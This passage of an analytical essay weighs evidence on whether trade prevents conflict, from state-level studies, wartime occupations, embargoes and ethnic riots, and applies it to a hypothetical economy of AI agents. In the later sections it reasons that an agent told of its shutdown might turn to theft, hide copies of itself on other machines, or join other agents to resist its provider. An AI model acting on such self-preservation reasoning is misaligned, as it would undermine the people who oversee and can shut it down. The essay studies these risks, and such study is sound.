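Suppose war destroys 10 per cent of capacity and makes trade with the enemy 30 per cent more expensive, but does not affect other trade. Let σ be 5 and V be 0.2. If two countries import nothing from each other and their imports from elsewhere are worth 20 per cent of their income, 64 per cent of their disputes turn into conflicts. If they also have imports from each other worth 10 per cent of their income, the figure falls to 44 per cent. If their imports from elsewhere then rise to 60 per cent of income, the figure rises to 51 per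 cent.

The data for 1950 to 2000 fit this pattern. Martin and colleagues used trade figures from four years earlier to limit reverse causation. Their estimates imply that, among bordering countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart, doubling a pair's trade with each other was associated with 8 per cent lower odds of conflict, while doubling the pair's trade with all other countries was associated with 21 per cent higher odds.

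They then estimated the combined effect of the growth in trade between 1970 and 2000 on the risk of conflict. Pairs of countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart had a 4.46 per cent risk in 2000. If their trade with each other had stayed at its 1970 level, the risk would have been 4.81 per cent. If instead their trade with other countries had stayed at its 1970 level, it would have been 3.41 per cent. With both at their 1970 levels, it would have been 3.67 per cent, so the growth of trade raised the risk by 21 per cent. The effect was extremely small for countries more than 2,000 kilometres apart, which have few disputes that could escalate.

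To deal with reverse causation more directly, Martin and colleagues also looked for outside influences that changed a pair's trade without affecting its political relations. They used Europe's lower tariffs for poor countries, which began in 1971, and economic growth in countries near the pair. Both main results held, though the result for trade with everyone else was more robust across their tests.

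Other researchers disagree about that result. Gartzke and Li, like Barbieri and Peters, found that more open countries had fewer disputes. One possible reason, according to the Cato Institute, an American think tank, is that countries prefer to do business with peaceful partners, so an attacker risks its trade with everyone. This would make s larger in the formula. But Martin and colleagues found that a conflict reduced the two sides' imports from other countries by at most about 5 per cent and had no clear effect on their exports. Their data leave out the world wars, which Glick and Taylor's larger estimate of 12 per cent includes.

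Thoenig derives a dilemma from a later version of the model. A country that fears war will want other suppliers in case its rival cuts it off. But once it has them, it would lose less from a war, which makes war more likely.

### A market of many agents

The same dilemma would face AI agents, since any sensible agent would keep a spare supplier. The model also shows how the number of traders matters. In a world of R equal countries, cheaper trade everywhere raises the risk of conflict for every pair if

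(λ/(σ − 1) − s)(R − 2) > t

With the numbers above, this is true when there are more than 14 countries. If there are only two, cheaper trade always makes war less likely. A market of a thousand agents is far past the point where more trade brings more conflict, because each partner is easy to replace.

A small penalty from everyone else would reverse this. In the market of a thousand, cheaper trade would make conflict less likely if a fight raised the cost of trading with all the other agents by 2.5 per cent. A boycott like the one in the earlier example could raise it that much, as could a modest surcharge for known thieves. The statistics on states therefore give some support to the view that many small agents would have to rely on reputation and courts.

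The model also assumes that goods can partly replace one another. Martin and colleagues say the result might reverse for goods that buyers need together, such as the parts of a machine. If an agent needs chips from one supplier, electricity from another and data from a third, having many partners does not make losing any of the three less harmful.

Two other differences between agents and states are less encouraging. Distance protects most pairs of countries, but it may not protect agents, because a program can try to break into a computer anywhere. Each agent also has far more possible opponents. At a yearly risk of 0.45 per cent per pair, a country with 199 possible opponents would average about 0.9 conflicts a year, while each agent in the economy of five thousand imagined at the start would average about 22. Each pair of agents would need to be much more peaceful than a pair of states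 for the agents' economy to feel equally safe.

### Other explanations for the peace

The apparent effect of trade on peace may come from something that usually accompanies trade. When Gartzke, Li and Boehmer added measures of money and finance to an earlier test by Oneal and Russett, those measures usually mattered and trade hardly did. Gartzke later developed this into the idea of a capitalist peace, in which rich countries with open capital markets have less to gain from taking land and can show resolve by accepting market losses. The point about land has the same weakness as Angell's argument, because an attacker could seize and use an AI economy's chips and power stations.

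The political scientist Michael Mousseau puts more weight on contracts. He argues that people who earn their living through contracts with strangers come to depend on a state that enforces them fairly, so they also want their government to uphold law abroad. His argument resembles the case for peace among AI agents, but it relies on voters' habits and political pressure, which agents may not have. *How the Wealth of Nations Conditions the Liberal Peace* (Mousseau, Hegre and Oneal, 2003) found that trade independently reduced fatal disputes, while the benefit of democracy depended on a country's wealth.

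The economists Matthew Jackson and Stephen Nei studied how trade supports alliances. In their model, alliances are costly, so a country drops an ally it does not currently need. That leaves some country vulnerable to attack, and the alliances have to change again. Without trade, the network of alliances is rarely stable. Trade gives allies a reason to stay together even when no one is threatening them, so it can prevent an attack even if the attacker and the victim never trade with each other. AI agents could get the same benefit if a victim's regular customers came to its defence.

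Consistent with this idea, Oneal and Russett report in *The Kantian Peace* that when interdependence was high worldwide, the risk of conflict was lower for all pairs of states, including those that did not depend on trade. This is weaker evidence than a comparison between pairs, because many other things changed along with the world's total trade.

### A newer test

Ito (2025), in *Trade and War, Revisited*, used data from 1976 to 2014 to compare, in effect, each pair of countries with itself over time. More trade went with fewer disputes, but the effect was small and depended on the type of government. For two democracies, his estimate implies that doubling trade lowered the yearly chance of a dispute by about 0.03 percentage points (the average across all pairs was 0.44 per cent). For two authoritarian states, he found no effect. Ito's explanation is that people who would lose from a war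 can vote out a democratic government, while autocrats have little reason to care about them.

If Ito is right, trade keeps the peace only where the people who would lose the trade have some control over the decision to fight. An AI agent that trades on its own account would bear the loss itself, so in this respect it might be easier to deter than an autocrat. An agent that takes orders from an owner who cares little about trade would not be easier to deter.

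Ito could not reproduce the main results of Martin and colleagues. With trade figures from four years earlier, neither kind of trade had a significant effect. Figures from the same year gave the predicted signs but are the most exposed to reverse causation. He also let the effect vary with distance. When he measured distance in kilometres, as is usual, trade with everyone else raised the risk only for countries less than about 170 kilometres apart. He also reports an error in how the tariff measure was calculated. After he corrected it, neither of the two outside influences gave usable results.

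In *Trade and War*, Lisa Martin, Gartzke and Zhang (2015) called the evidence inconclusive, and it still is. The firmest finding is that conflict reduces trade. Countries whose trade with each other matters to their incomes probably have somewhat fewer disputes, mainly if they are neighbours, major powers or democracies. The claim that two countries' trade with other countries makes war between them more likely has good theoretical support, but its support in the data is doubtful after Ito's test.

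### The few largest wars

Nearly all these studies count disputes, and most disputes are small. Of the 2,390 cases in Martin and colleagues' data, 453 (19 per cent) were wars. The rest ranged from troop movements to attacks that killed fewer than 1,000 soldiers. When Martin and colleagues counted only wars, the signs of their estimates stayed the same, but the estimate for trade between the two countries was only weakly significant. Even that test counts a war that kills 1,000 soldiers the same as one that kills millions.

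The difference matters because a few wars cause most of the deaths. The political scientist Lars-Erik Cederman and the computer scientist Aaron Clauset have both found that the sizes of past wars roughly follow a power law, in which very large events are rare but much less rare than they would be under a bell curve. Suppose that the largest of 100 wars kills 10 million people, the second largest a quarter as many, the third a ninth as many, and so on down to the hundredth, which kills 1,000. Together they kill about 16.3 million people. The largest war causes 61 per cent of those deaths and the smallest 90 together cause 5 per cent, so trade that prevented only the small wars would do little to reduce the total harm.

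Martin and colleagues expect global trade to have the opposite effect, bringing more local wars but fewer world wars. Their formula treats a world war as a fight between two coalitions, and with only two sides, more trade always makes war less likely. In the example of 100 wars, doubling the number of small wars would add 5 per cent to the expected deaths, while cutting the chance of the largest by a tenth would remove 6 per cent, so the two changes together would slightly reduce expected deaths. According to VoxEU's *Make trade not war?*, the same researchers found a similar pattern within countries, where trade deters severe civil conflicts but encourages milder ones.

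A struggle between people and a coalition of AIs would also have two sides, so this prediction would be good news if it were right. Martin and colleagues say they cannot test it directly. A long peace would not confirm it, because even if wars on the scale of the world wars came at random, once every 50 years on average, there would be a one in five chance of 80 years without one. The studies of pairs do not settle the question either, because none of them covers the Second World War beyond its first year. Oneal and Russett kept only the first year of each world war, Barbieri's data end in 1938, and those of Martin and colleagues begin in 1950.

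## Historical cases: conquest that paid and dependence that led to war

Studies of trade and conflict barely cover the Second World War, but it provides good evidence of what a conqueror can take from a modern economy. Angell thought a conqueror would gain nothing, because confiscating property would destroy credit and respecting it would leave the wealth with its owners, but Germany avoided both problems in France.

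### What Germany took

After the armistice of June 1940, Germany made France pay for the army that occupied it. The charge was 400 million francs a day, far more than the occupation cost. The Banque de France, the French central bank, credited the francs to a German account, and German buyers spent them on French goods. Germany also fixed an exchange rate that overvalued its currency by half or more. French negotiators protested that with so much money "the Germans will be able to buy the whole of France". *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) gives the payments for each year. The first and last figures cover only part of a year.

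| Year | Payments to Germany (billion francs) | Share of French GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 81.6 | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8% |
| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9% |
| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5% |
| 1944 | 206.3 | 27.9% |

The shares are somewhat too high because the GDP figures leave out a large black market. Even so, after adjusting for inflation, the payments came to 111 per cent of France's output in 1939. That total excludes the goods that German forces seized, mostly in 1940.

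Germany and the collaborating French government at Vichy robbed Jewish owners outright. Most other French owners kept their farms and firms, and German customers paid them. The money came from the Vichy government, which raised it in roughly equal parts through taxes, bonds and newly created francs. A French finance inspector later wrote that the Germans had always paid properly, but with money they had stolen from the French.

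This method, like the land tax in the earlier example, takes people's income but leaves title deeds and contracts in force. AI agents that controlled a government could therefore use it without making one another fear for their own property.

The political scientist Peter Liberman argued in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that a ruthless conqueror can profit from an industrial economy, using the German occupations along with Japanese, French and Soviet ones as evidence. According to Occhino and colleagues, he found that France provided about half of the income Germany extracted from occupied Western Europe, although the Netherlands, Belgium and Norway paid at higher rates. Times Higher Education's *Vassals can be good for you* (1996) reports his overall estimate that a surly vassal is worth about half as much as a committed ally.

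Scherner and White's later *Paying for Hitler's War* also reports large transfers, with money from abroad covering between a quarter and a third of Germany's war costs. France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output, while Denmark delivered about a tenth. Richer economies generally yielded more than poorer ones. Liberman argues that this is because people in an industrial society depend on wages and bought food, so an occupier can make them choose between working and starving.

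His calculation leaves out the cost of the fighting and of retaliation by other countries. He accepts that those costs make most expansion "dangerous and unprofitable". France's modern economy helped pay for Germany's war for four years, until a stronger coalition defeated Germany. The occupation is therefore evidence that third-party enforcement can make attack unprofitable, but it is little evidence that attack is unprofitable without such enforcement.

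### Would a modern economy be harder to seize?

Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, objects that Liberman's choice of cases favours his conclusion. The sample includes only countries that an invader defeated and controlled well enough to start extracting wealth. Britain, which might have been much harder to exploit, is missing because Germany never conquered it. The only post-1945 case, the Soviet empire in Eastern Europe, appears to have been a net loss for Moscow. Brooks cites a 1988 report that put Soviet subsidies to the region at $17 billion a year.

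Brooks mainly argues that production has changed since the 1940s. Firms now spread their work across countries, so a car's engine may come from one country, its body from another and its transmission from a third. An invader that captures the transmission factory still has to make or buy everything else to build a car. It could try to sell the transmissions, but foreign carmakers would soon look for a supplier unlikely to be bombed or confiscated. They would also stop investing in the factory, so it would become outdated.

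Knowledge is harder still to exploit. Skilled workers may flee before the invader closes the border. Those who stay are hard to supervise, because a manager cannot easily tell whether an engineer is shirking or thinking about a hard problem. Investors are reluctant to fund risky ideas under a ruler who can take the profits. Money can also leave before an army reaches the banks. When Iraqi forces searched the bank computers in Kuwait City in August 1990, the deposits had already been sent abroad electronically.

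Brooks argues for these effects but does not measure them. He thinks none is decisive alone, and that together they matter only in the most advanced economies. They are still useful for comparing the things an attacker might want in an economy of AI agents.

A data centre is more like a French factory of 1940 than like Brooks's car industry. Its owner cannot move it out of an attacker's reach, and an attacker who seizes it can run programs on it without persuading a conquered workforce to cooperate. The attacker would still need electricity, repairs and eventually new chips, which come from a supply chain as dispersed as any that Brooks describes. If the chips stay useful for five years, the attacker gets at most five years of computing from them. That might be enough to make the attack worthwhile, since Germany profited from occupying France even though the occupation lasted only four years.

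The weights of an AI model, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are knowledge in a form that thieves can copy. Most of Brooks's argument doesn't apply to them, because a thief doesn't have to stop workers from fleeing or shirking, or send an army to occupy the place the weights came from. His point about innovation still applies, since a thief who takes a model gets neither the researchers nor the data that would produce the next one. The theft is therefore worth most to someone who needs the model only for a short time, for example to carry out another attack.

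How hard it is to seize money in an account depends on who can change the record. A bank can freeze or reverse a transfer, so money in a bank is about as hard to seize as the Kuwaiti deposits were. With many cryptocurrencies, anyone who has the secret key can move the money and nobody can reverse the transfer, so stealing a key is more like stealing gold.

The attacker's own earning power also matters. *Crude Calculations* (2021) tries to explain why powerful countries no longer conquer weak ones with easily extracted wealth, such as oil. It argues that a productive country gives up more when it puts its resources into conquest, although productivity also has an opposing effect on the profits. That opposing effect could be large for an AI agent, because a highly productive agent would earn more from every machine it captured as well as from honest work.

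### When a party expects to be cut off

When seizing an asset can be profitable, the decision to attack depends heavily on whether the attacker could keep getting the same thing through trade. Snyder (2015), in *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, sets out the two traditional views of dependence on trade. Liberals hold that it promotes peace by making war more costly. Realists reply that a dependent state is vulnerable and may try to seize the resources and markets it needs.

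The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that each view is right under different conditions. His theory focuses on a state's trade expectations, meaning what it believes about its future access to the goods it depends on. A dependent state has a strong reason to keep the peace if it expects trade to continue, but it has a reason to fight while it still can if it expects its suppliers to cut it off.

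A simple version of the theory has three quantities. Let B be the benefit of continued trade, C the harm from being cut off, and q the probability that trade continues. The expected value of staying at peace is then

qB − (1 − q)C

and the state fights if a war is worth more than this. The harm C can be larger than B, because a country that has built its industry around an import may be worse off without it than if it had never bought any. Suppose one state has a B of 10 and a C of 30, while a second state is twice as dependent, with a B of 20 and a C of 60. Suppose also that war is worth −10 to both.

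| Probability that trade continues | Value of peace, less dependent state | Value of peace, more dependent state |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 12 |
| 60% | −6 | −12 |
| 40% | −14 | −28 |

When q is 90 per cent, peace is better for both states, and the more dependent one has more to lose by fighting. At 60 per cent, only the more dependent state prefers war, and at 40 per cent both do. With these numbers, dependence makes peace more attractive when q is above 75 per cent and less attractive below that.

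In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), Copeland examined forty periods of great-power history. He concluded that interdependence had a moderate to strong causal role in thirty of them, according to a review in the online foreign policy magazine Responsible Statecraft. The count depends on one scholar's reading of each period, and it is often hard to distinguish what leaders expected from what they later said they had expected. Their expectations are easier to check when they argued about a known stock of a single good.

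### Japan's oil

Japan produced very little oil. Lehmann (2009) finds that the United States had become Japan's largest and most stable supplier by the late 1920s, partly because American leaders wanted to keep Japan from moving back towards Britain. By 1940 America supplied about four-fifths of Japan's oil. The supply had always depended on American strategy, which was changing because Japan had been fighting a war of conquest in China since 1937.

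The United States restricted the trade in steps. It ended its commercial treaty with Japan in January 1940, limited sales of high-grade aviation fuel that summer, and stopped selling scrap iron in the autumn, after Japanese troops entered northern Indochina. Each step hurt Japan somewhat and gave its leaders reason to think oil might be next. They tried to buy much more oil from the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, but the talks failed in June 1941.

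In July, Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, which brought them closer to the Dutch oilfields. The United States froze Japanese assets, as did Britain and the Dutch authorities. President Roosevelt had apparently meant to let some oil through under licence, but Japan could not pay for it because American officials did not release the frozen money. The freeze became a complete embargo, and Japan's leaders could not know whether it would ever end.

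Japan had roughly two years' supply of oil at its peacetime rate of use, and less if it went to war. In October the chief of the naval staff, Admiral Nagano Osami, told his colleagues that the navy was burning 400 tons an hour. At that rate, a year's delay would use about 3.5 million tons. The navy also estimated that American shipbuilding would reduce its strength from about 70 per cent of the American navy's in 1941 to about 30 per cent by 1944.

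The leaders considered three courses. Japan could give up its conquests in return for oil, but the army refused to leave China. It could wait and become weaker every month. Or it could seize the Dutch East Indies, which produced more oil than Japan used, and attack the American forces that might interfere. On 6 September, at a conference before the emperor, the leaders resolved to prepare for war and to decide on it if diplomacy had not succeeded by early October. In November Japan offered to leave southern Indochina if the United States restored its oil. The United States called in reply for Japan to withdraw from all of Indochina and from China. Japan finally decided on war on 1 December and attacked Pearl Harbor six days later.

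Nagano and his colleagues did not expect to win a long war. They went to war in 1941 because they thought their odds would be worse in 1943, and because they considered peace without oil worse than war in either year. This is Powell's problem of shifting power, in which a side that expects to become weaker attacks early. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that standard models of this kind predict that a rising state will wait, yet Germany and Japan were weak, rising states when they went to war. The embargo helps explain why Japan didn't wait, since it had been gaining strength but could now expect to lose it.

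The embargo doesn't explain Japan's ambitions, however. Japan had seized Manchuria in 1931, when it could buy all the American oil it wanted, and the United States imposed the embargo because Japan kept expanding. Copeland argues that Japan tried hard to make peace with the United States until 1941. Even if he is right, Japan wanted to keep a large part of China under that peace. Falling trade expectations explain well when Japan attacked and which target it chose. A realist could reply that the wish to escape dependence had driven Japanese policy for years before the embargo.

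Japan captured the oilfields within months and soon had them producing. But the oil had to reach Japan by sea, and American submarines sank the tankers. By the spring of 1945, almost no oil was arriving. As with Brooks's transmission factory, Japan controlled only one part of a supply chain that its enemy could cut elsewhere.

### The test of 1914

People often cite the First World War as proof that trade does not prevent war. Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 even though they were close trading partners. Britain bought more German goods than any other country did, Germany was one of Britain's best customers, and London underwriters insured much of the German merchant fleet.

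Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Trading on Preconceptions*, reply that the First World War began among the less interdependent powers of Eastern Europe, where crises regularly turned violent. The more integrated western powers had tied themselves to these states, which left decisions about war to governments with less to lose from it. Gartzke and Lupu think Europe might have avoided the war if the eastern powers had been as integrated as the western ones, or if the western powers had been less bound to them.

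The reply is a good answer to the charge that 1914 refutes the trade thesis, because the thesis predicts conflict where there is little trade. It gives less support to the claim that trade was a strong restraint. Britain and Germany knew what a war would cost their merchants, but they still joined a quarrel that had begun among others. Mulligan and Levy argue in *Rethinking Power Politics in an Interdependent World, 1871–1914* that interdependence raised the cost of a general war and gave governments other ways to influence one another, such as loans and trade deals, but also helped create the conditions that made a general war more likely after 1911.

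Peace among AI agents could fail in the same way if agents that trade heavily promise to defend others that trade very little. For instance, a large trading firm's agents might guarantee the safety of a military system that sells nothing and loses nothing when markets close.

### Hubs that one party controls

Britain and Germany each bought from many countries through many firms, but much of today's trade passes through networks with a few central hubs. Whoever controls a hub has power over everyone who uses it. In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman called the use of this power "weaponized interdependence." A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the "panopticon effect," or shut others out, which they call the "chokepoint effect."

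Their best-known example is SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment instructions between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the American government obtained access to SWIFT's records to trace money going to terrorists. In 2012, under European and American pressure, SWIFT disconnected sanctioned Iranian banks. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments had SWIFT disconnect several large Russian banks and froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves.

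Western leaders had warned Russia of severe sanctions before the invasion, but Russia invaded anyway. One possible reason is that Russia held a chokepoint of its own. It supplied about 45 per cent of the European Union's gas imports in 2021, mostly through pipelines that Europe could not replace quickly. The Russian government may have expected that Europeans would not risk a winter without this gas. In the months after the invasion, Russia cut off most of the supply, and European gas prices briefly rose to more than ten times their usual level.

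Europe then used less gas and bought more from elsewhere, much of it liquefied and shipped. By 2023 Russia's share of Europe's gas imports had fallen to about 15 per cent. Russia could not easily sell the gas Europe no longer bought, because the pipelines from its western fields ran to Europe. Both sides had depended heavily on the trade, and both lost when it collapsed. The case also shows that a chokepoint gives power only until customers find a substitute.

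The United States and China have since used chokepoints against each other. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China since October 2022. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets for cars, weapons and electronics. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of them, and some carmakers outside China soon had to halt production for lack of magnets. That October, China announced much wider controls, which would have covered some foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese material.

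Within weeks the two governments agreed to a truce. China suspended the October controls for a year but kept the licences it had introduced in April. The United States suspended a new rule that would have extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. It also loosened some of its chip controls, and in January 2026 it began to consider case by case whether to allow sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, to China.

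Dependence on both sides seems to have restrained escalation here, since each government could seriously harm the other and chose to bargain. But both are also investing in substitutes, the United States in mines and magnet factories and China in its own chip industry. If one succeeds well before the other, it will have less to lose from a complete break. Its rival, if it sees this coming, will have a reason to act first.

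### Agents that rent from a few providers

Four conditions made dependence dangerous in these cases: one party controlled most of the supply, the buyer had no good substitute, the buyer expected to lose access, and it had limited time before it could no longer fight. Japan in 1941 met all four. Europe was in less danger in 2022 because it bought less than half of its imported gas from Russia. It could not replace that gas quickly, but it found other suppliers and did not consider seizing Russian gasfields.

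Many AI agents would meet the first condition from the start. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already sell more than half of the world's cloud computing, and their data centres depend on advanced chips that come mostly from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC. Thousands of small, competing agents could still all depend on the same few firms.

Whether an agent had a substitute would depend on whether it could move. An agent that could take its weights, memory and money to another provider would be in a position like Europe's. One that existed only on its provider's machines, under a licence that forbade copying, would be worse off than Japan, because it could not replace its supply and would have no reserves.

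Some agents' expectations would routinely fall, because providers retire old models. Suppose an agent expects to earn $1,000 a month for a hundred months, or $100,000 in all. It could try to steal computing time worth $100,000, with a 5 per cent chance of success, but it would lose all its future earnings by trying. The attempt is worth $5,000 on average, so the agent does far better to keep working. If its provider then announces that it will shut the agent down in a month, honest work is worth only $1,000 and theft becomes the better choice.

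A provider that cuts off thieves but not innocent agents gives every other agent a reason to behave. Its view of what runs on its machines would also help it catch thieves. Providers could therefore be the most effective police in the economy. But the threat of being cut off deters only agents that expect to keep their access if they behave well. The power to cut agents off would also make providers an attractive target.

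The fourth condition depends on how much warning the agents get. Japan could fight because it had stored oil. Nobody can store computing time, so an agent that loses its machine without notice cannot act. Sudden shutdowns would therefore leave no time for an attack, while long notice periods would give agents a window like Japan's. But agents that knew they might be shut down without notice would have reason to hide copies of themselves on other machines beforehand, so that they could still act after a shutdown, as Japan could with its stored oil.

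A large provider's decision would also affect thousands of agents at once. If the provider announced that it would stop serving all agents of one type, they would all have the same reason to resist and the same deadline, and each would know that the others did too. They could then act together with very little planning, and as a group they would no longer be small actors. A guaranteed right to move to another provider would remove most of their motive to resist, provided that other providers would take them.

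## Evidence from merchants, towns and armed firms

Merchants and townspeople resemble the small agents in the claim more than states do. They are numerous, few could defeat the rest, and some have had to trade with armed strangers where no court would hear a complaint.

### Ports with few riots

Some Indian towns have a long record of riots between Hindus and Muslims, while others have had almost none. *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (Jha 2013) traces part of the difference to trade between India and the Middle East, which had declined by 1700. Muslim merchants dominated shipping on that route for most of the thousand years before then. The yearly pilgrimage to Mecca created the world's largest textile market, which non-Muslims could not enter. Hindus who wanted to sell cloth there needed Muslim partners.

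Jha uses a model to explain why this arrangement favoured peace. If a newcomer sells the same thing as a strong local, the local gains by attacking because he takes the newcomer's property and may also frighten a competitor out of town. But if the newcomer sells something the local needs and cannot produce, driving him away makes that thing scarce and expensive.

For the peace to last, the locals must also be unable to seize or easily copy whatever makes the newcomers useful. Attackers can take land and machines and learn many crafts, but nobody could steal the pilgrimage network, and it was too big for Hindu merchants to build another. The newcomers also had to share their gains, because large profits tempt people to rob, especially in a bad year. Any Muslim could enter the trade by following the pilgrims, so competition between Muslim merchants gave local people better prices.

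Jha identified 59 towns that had been overseas ports in the medieval period and counted later riots.

| Towns | Number | Share with a Hindu-Muslim riot, 1850–1950 |
|---|---|---|
| Medieval ports | 59 | 10% |
| Natural harbours that were not medieval ports | 53 | 17% |
| All towns that were not medieval ports | 476 | 42% |

After adjusting for geography and political history, he estimates that a medieval port was about 25 percentage points less likely to have had a riot than a similar town, and had about a fifth as many riots. The unadjusted gap between the ports and the other natural harbours is only seven points, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on those adjustments.

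Muslim traders might have chosen towns that were already peaceful. To check this, Jha used the shape of the medieval coastline. Ships needed shelter from the monsoon, so an inlet made a town more likely to become a port, whatever its people were like. The results also suggest that medieval ports had fewer riots, but they are imprecise. Only one of six estimates of the effect on the chance of any riot is even weakly significant.

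Two other checks are more persuasive. Thirteen of the ports had silted up by 1901 and could no longer receive ships, but most of Jha's estimates show about the same reduction in riots there as in the other ports. Towns that were overseas ports in 1907 showed no reduction. The peace therefore seems to have come from the medieval trade rather than from shipping in general. Towns on inland trade routes were more likely to have riots than other towns. Jha attributes this to merchants moving goods overland in short stages, each of which Hindus could copy.

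Institutions that grew up around the trade may explain why its effects lasted so long. Merchant guilds organised boycotts and petitions when a powerful person threatened members of one religion. Muslim traders paid for waterworks and even for Hindu temples. An Afghan army sacked the Hindu temple at Somnath in 1026, but in 1262 the authorities of the rebuilt temple gave land to a Muslim trader from Hormuz so that he would settle in the neighbouring port.

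Most AI agents would fail Jha's test, because an attacker who obtains an agent's software can copy its skills. A reputation among thousands of customers would be harder to take, unless a thief could steal the password and trade under the victim's name.

Large markets weaken the motive to drive out a competitor. If two agents split a market worth $1 million a year equally, removing one gives the other an extra $500,000 a year. If a thousand agents share it equally, removing one gives each survivor only about $1 more. An agent would hardly start a fight for that, though it might still want what the competitor owned.

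### When lenders became targets

Jews in the Russian Empire also provided services that their neighbours needed, but this did not always protect them. Grosfeld, Sakalli and Zhuravskaya's *Middleman Minorities and Ethnic Violence* covers the years 1800 to 1927 in the Pale of Settlement, the western region where the empire required most Jews to live. Mobs attacked Jews when an economic shock coincided with political turmoil, mostly in places where Jews dominated moneylending and the grain trade.

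In calm years, lenders would postpone or forgive their customers' debts after a bad harvest, because both sides expected to keep dealing with each other. According to Grosfeld and colleagues, political turmoil ended that expectation. Debtors could no longer credibly promise to pay later, so lenders demanded their money at once, and violence followed. Copeland similarly argues that dependence between states becomes dangerous when one of them expects the trade to end.

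### Giving voters shares

A person who owns part of an economy might want peace even if they sell nothing to the other side. Jha and Shayo (2019), in *Valuing Peace*, tested a version of this idea before the Israeli election of March 2015. They recruited 1,345 Jewish Israelis who had voted before and randomly chose 1,036 of them to receive financial assets worth $50 or $100. Most got assets that tracked Israeli or Palestinian share prices, and the rest got vouchers to invest. Each week, for up to seven weeks, recipients could trade a tenth of their holdings, and they lost that tenth if they made no decision.

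Jha and Shayo asked about politics in separate surveys so that participants would not connect those questions with the rest of the study. When they later asked participants what the study was for, only one mentioned the election.

In the group without assets, 25 per cent voted for left-wing parties, which favoured new peace talks, and 36 per cent for right-wing parties, which were sceptical of them. In the group with assets, each side got 31 per cent. After adjustments for differences between the groups, the assets raised the left's vote by 4 to 6 percentage points and lowered the right's by 4 to 5. A year later, among the 943 people who answered again, those who had received assets still leaned further left.

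Self-interest does not seem to explain the change. Jha and Shayo had cashed out a third of the investors just before the election, and those investors moved left at least as much as the ones who still held shares. The investors had come to expect a peace agreement to do more for Israel's economy, though not for their own finances.

The study's sample had twice the normal share of centrist voters, who change parties more easily, but the effect remained after Jha and Shayo corrected for this. They found no effect on votes in the West Bank or the Jerusalem region. They measured only votes and opinions, and a person who votes for peace talks may never have been likely to attack anyone.

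The result is therefore more relevant to the people who own AI agents, and who may decide what those agents do, than to the agents themselves. An agent that already understood the economy would learn little from holding shares, and its financial stake would be too small to restrain it. If an agent owned a thousandth of the economy and stole $10 in a way that destroyed $100 of wealth elsewhere, its share of the damage would be 10 cents. It would have to own more than a tenth of the economy for its losses to exceed the $10 it stole.

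### Coffee and oil in Colombia

Wages influence whether people who might join an armed group choose work or violence. Dube and Vargas Duque (2013), in *Commodity price shocks and civil conflict*, studied this choice in Colombia, where left-wing guerrillas, right-wing paramilitaries and the government were fighting a civil war. They compared how violence changed with world commodity prices in more than 950 municipalities from 1988 to 2005.

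The price of coffee fell by 68 per cent between 1997 and 2003. In places that grew more coffee, wages and working hours fell more and violence rose more. The fall in price led to 18 per cent more guerrilla attacks, 31 per cent more paramilitary attacks and 14 per cent more deaths in coffee areas, relative to other areas.

Oil prices rose by 137 per cent between 1998 and 2005, and this also increased violence. Paramilitary attacks rose by an extra 14 per cent in oil-producing areas. Local governments there received more oil royalties, and kidnappings of politicians and other leaders increased.

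Dube and Vargas Duque attribute each result to a different effect. Coffee takes a lot of labour, so a lower price mainly reduces what people can earn by working, and they give up less by joining an armed group (the opportunity cost effect). Oil takes few workers, so a higher price does little for local wages but leaves more money to seize (the rapacity effect).

Violence generally becomes more likely when seizure becomes more profitable relative to work. If a person earns w by working and could seize S in an attack that succeeds with probability p, then, ignoring punishment, attacking is more profitable on average when pS is greater than w. The fall in coffee prices lowered w, and the rise in oil prices raised S.

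Studies of other countries broadly support this rule. Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2021), in *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, combined the results of natural experiments from around the world and found no average effect of commodity prices on conflict, because opposite effects cancelled out. Higher prices for farm goods reduced conflict, while higher prices for oil and for minerals that people dig by hand, such as diamonds from riverbeds, increased it. Digging by hand employs many people, but the minerals are easy to carry away, and the temptation to steal them seems to outweigh the better wages.

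The farm result is less secure than the oil result. When Blair and colleagues allowed the true effect to differ from study to study, their estimate for farm goods shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. But some of the variation fits the rule. In one of the studies they cite, higher banana prices worsened conflict where large plantations grew the fruit, but not where small, labour-intensive farms did.

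It was also unclear whether the rule applied to the deadliest conflicts. Ciccone (2025), in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, looked at 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007. When he held each country's mix of exports fixed, he found that a large rise in farm prices (one standard deviation) made the start of a civil war about 30 per cent less likely. When he let the mix change from year to year, as an earlier study had done, the effect was no longer significant. Fixing the mix is the better choice here because trouble before a war can change what a country exports.

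An economy of AI agents could resemble an oil region more than a coffee region. If competition keeps an agent's wage close to the rent on its machine, a boom that doubles the rent leaves the agent no better off but doubles the value of a stolen machine. An agent that owned its machine would be more like a small farmer, because the boom would also raise its income from honest work. So peace may depend as much on who owns the machines as on how much the agents trade.

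### Order among merchants

Wages and prices affect how tempting theft is, but merchants have also found ways to punish it without much help from a state. In the earlier example of a thousand traders, a boycott by a small part of the market was enough to deter a thief. The example did not explain how the traders would learn about the theft or why they would join the boycott.

The economist Avner Greif found an answer to both questions in the letters of the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who did business around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Egypt might send goods to an agent in Sicily, who could sell them and lie about the price. Greif argued that the Maghribis formed a coalition whose members hired one another as agents and refused to hire anyone who had cheated a member. News of cheating spread through their business letters.

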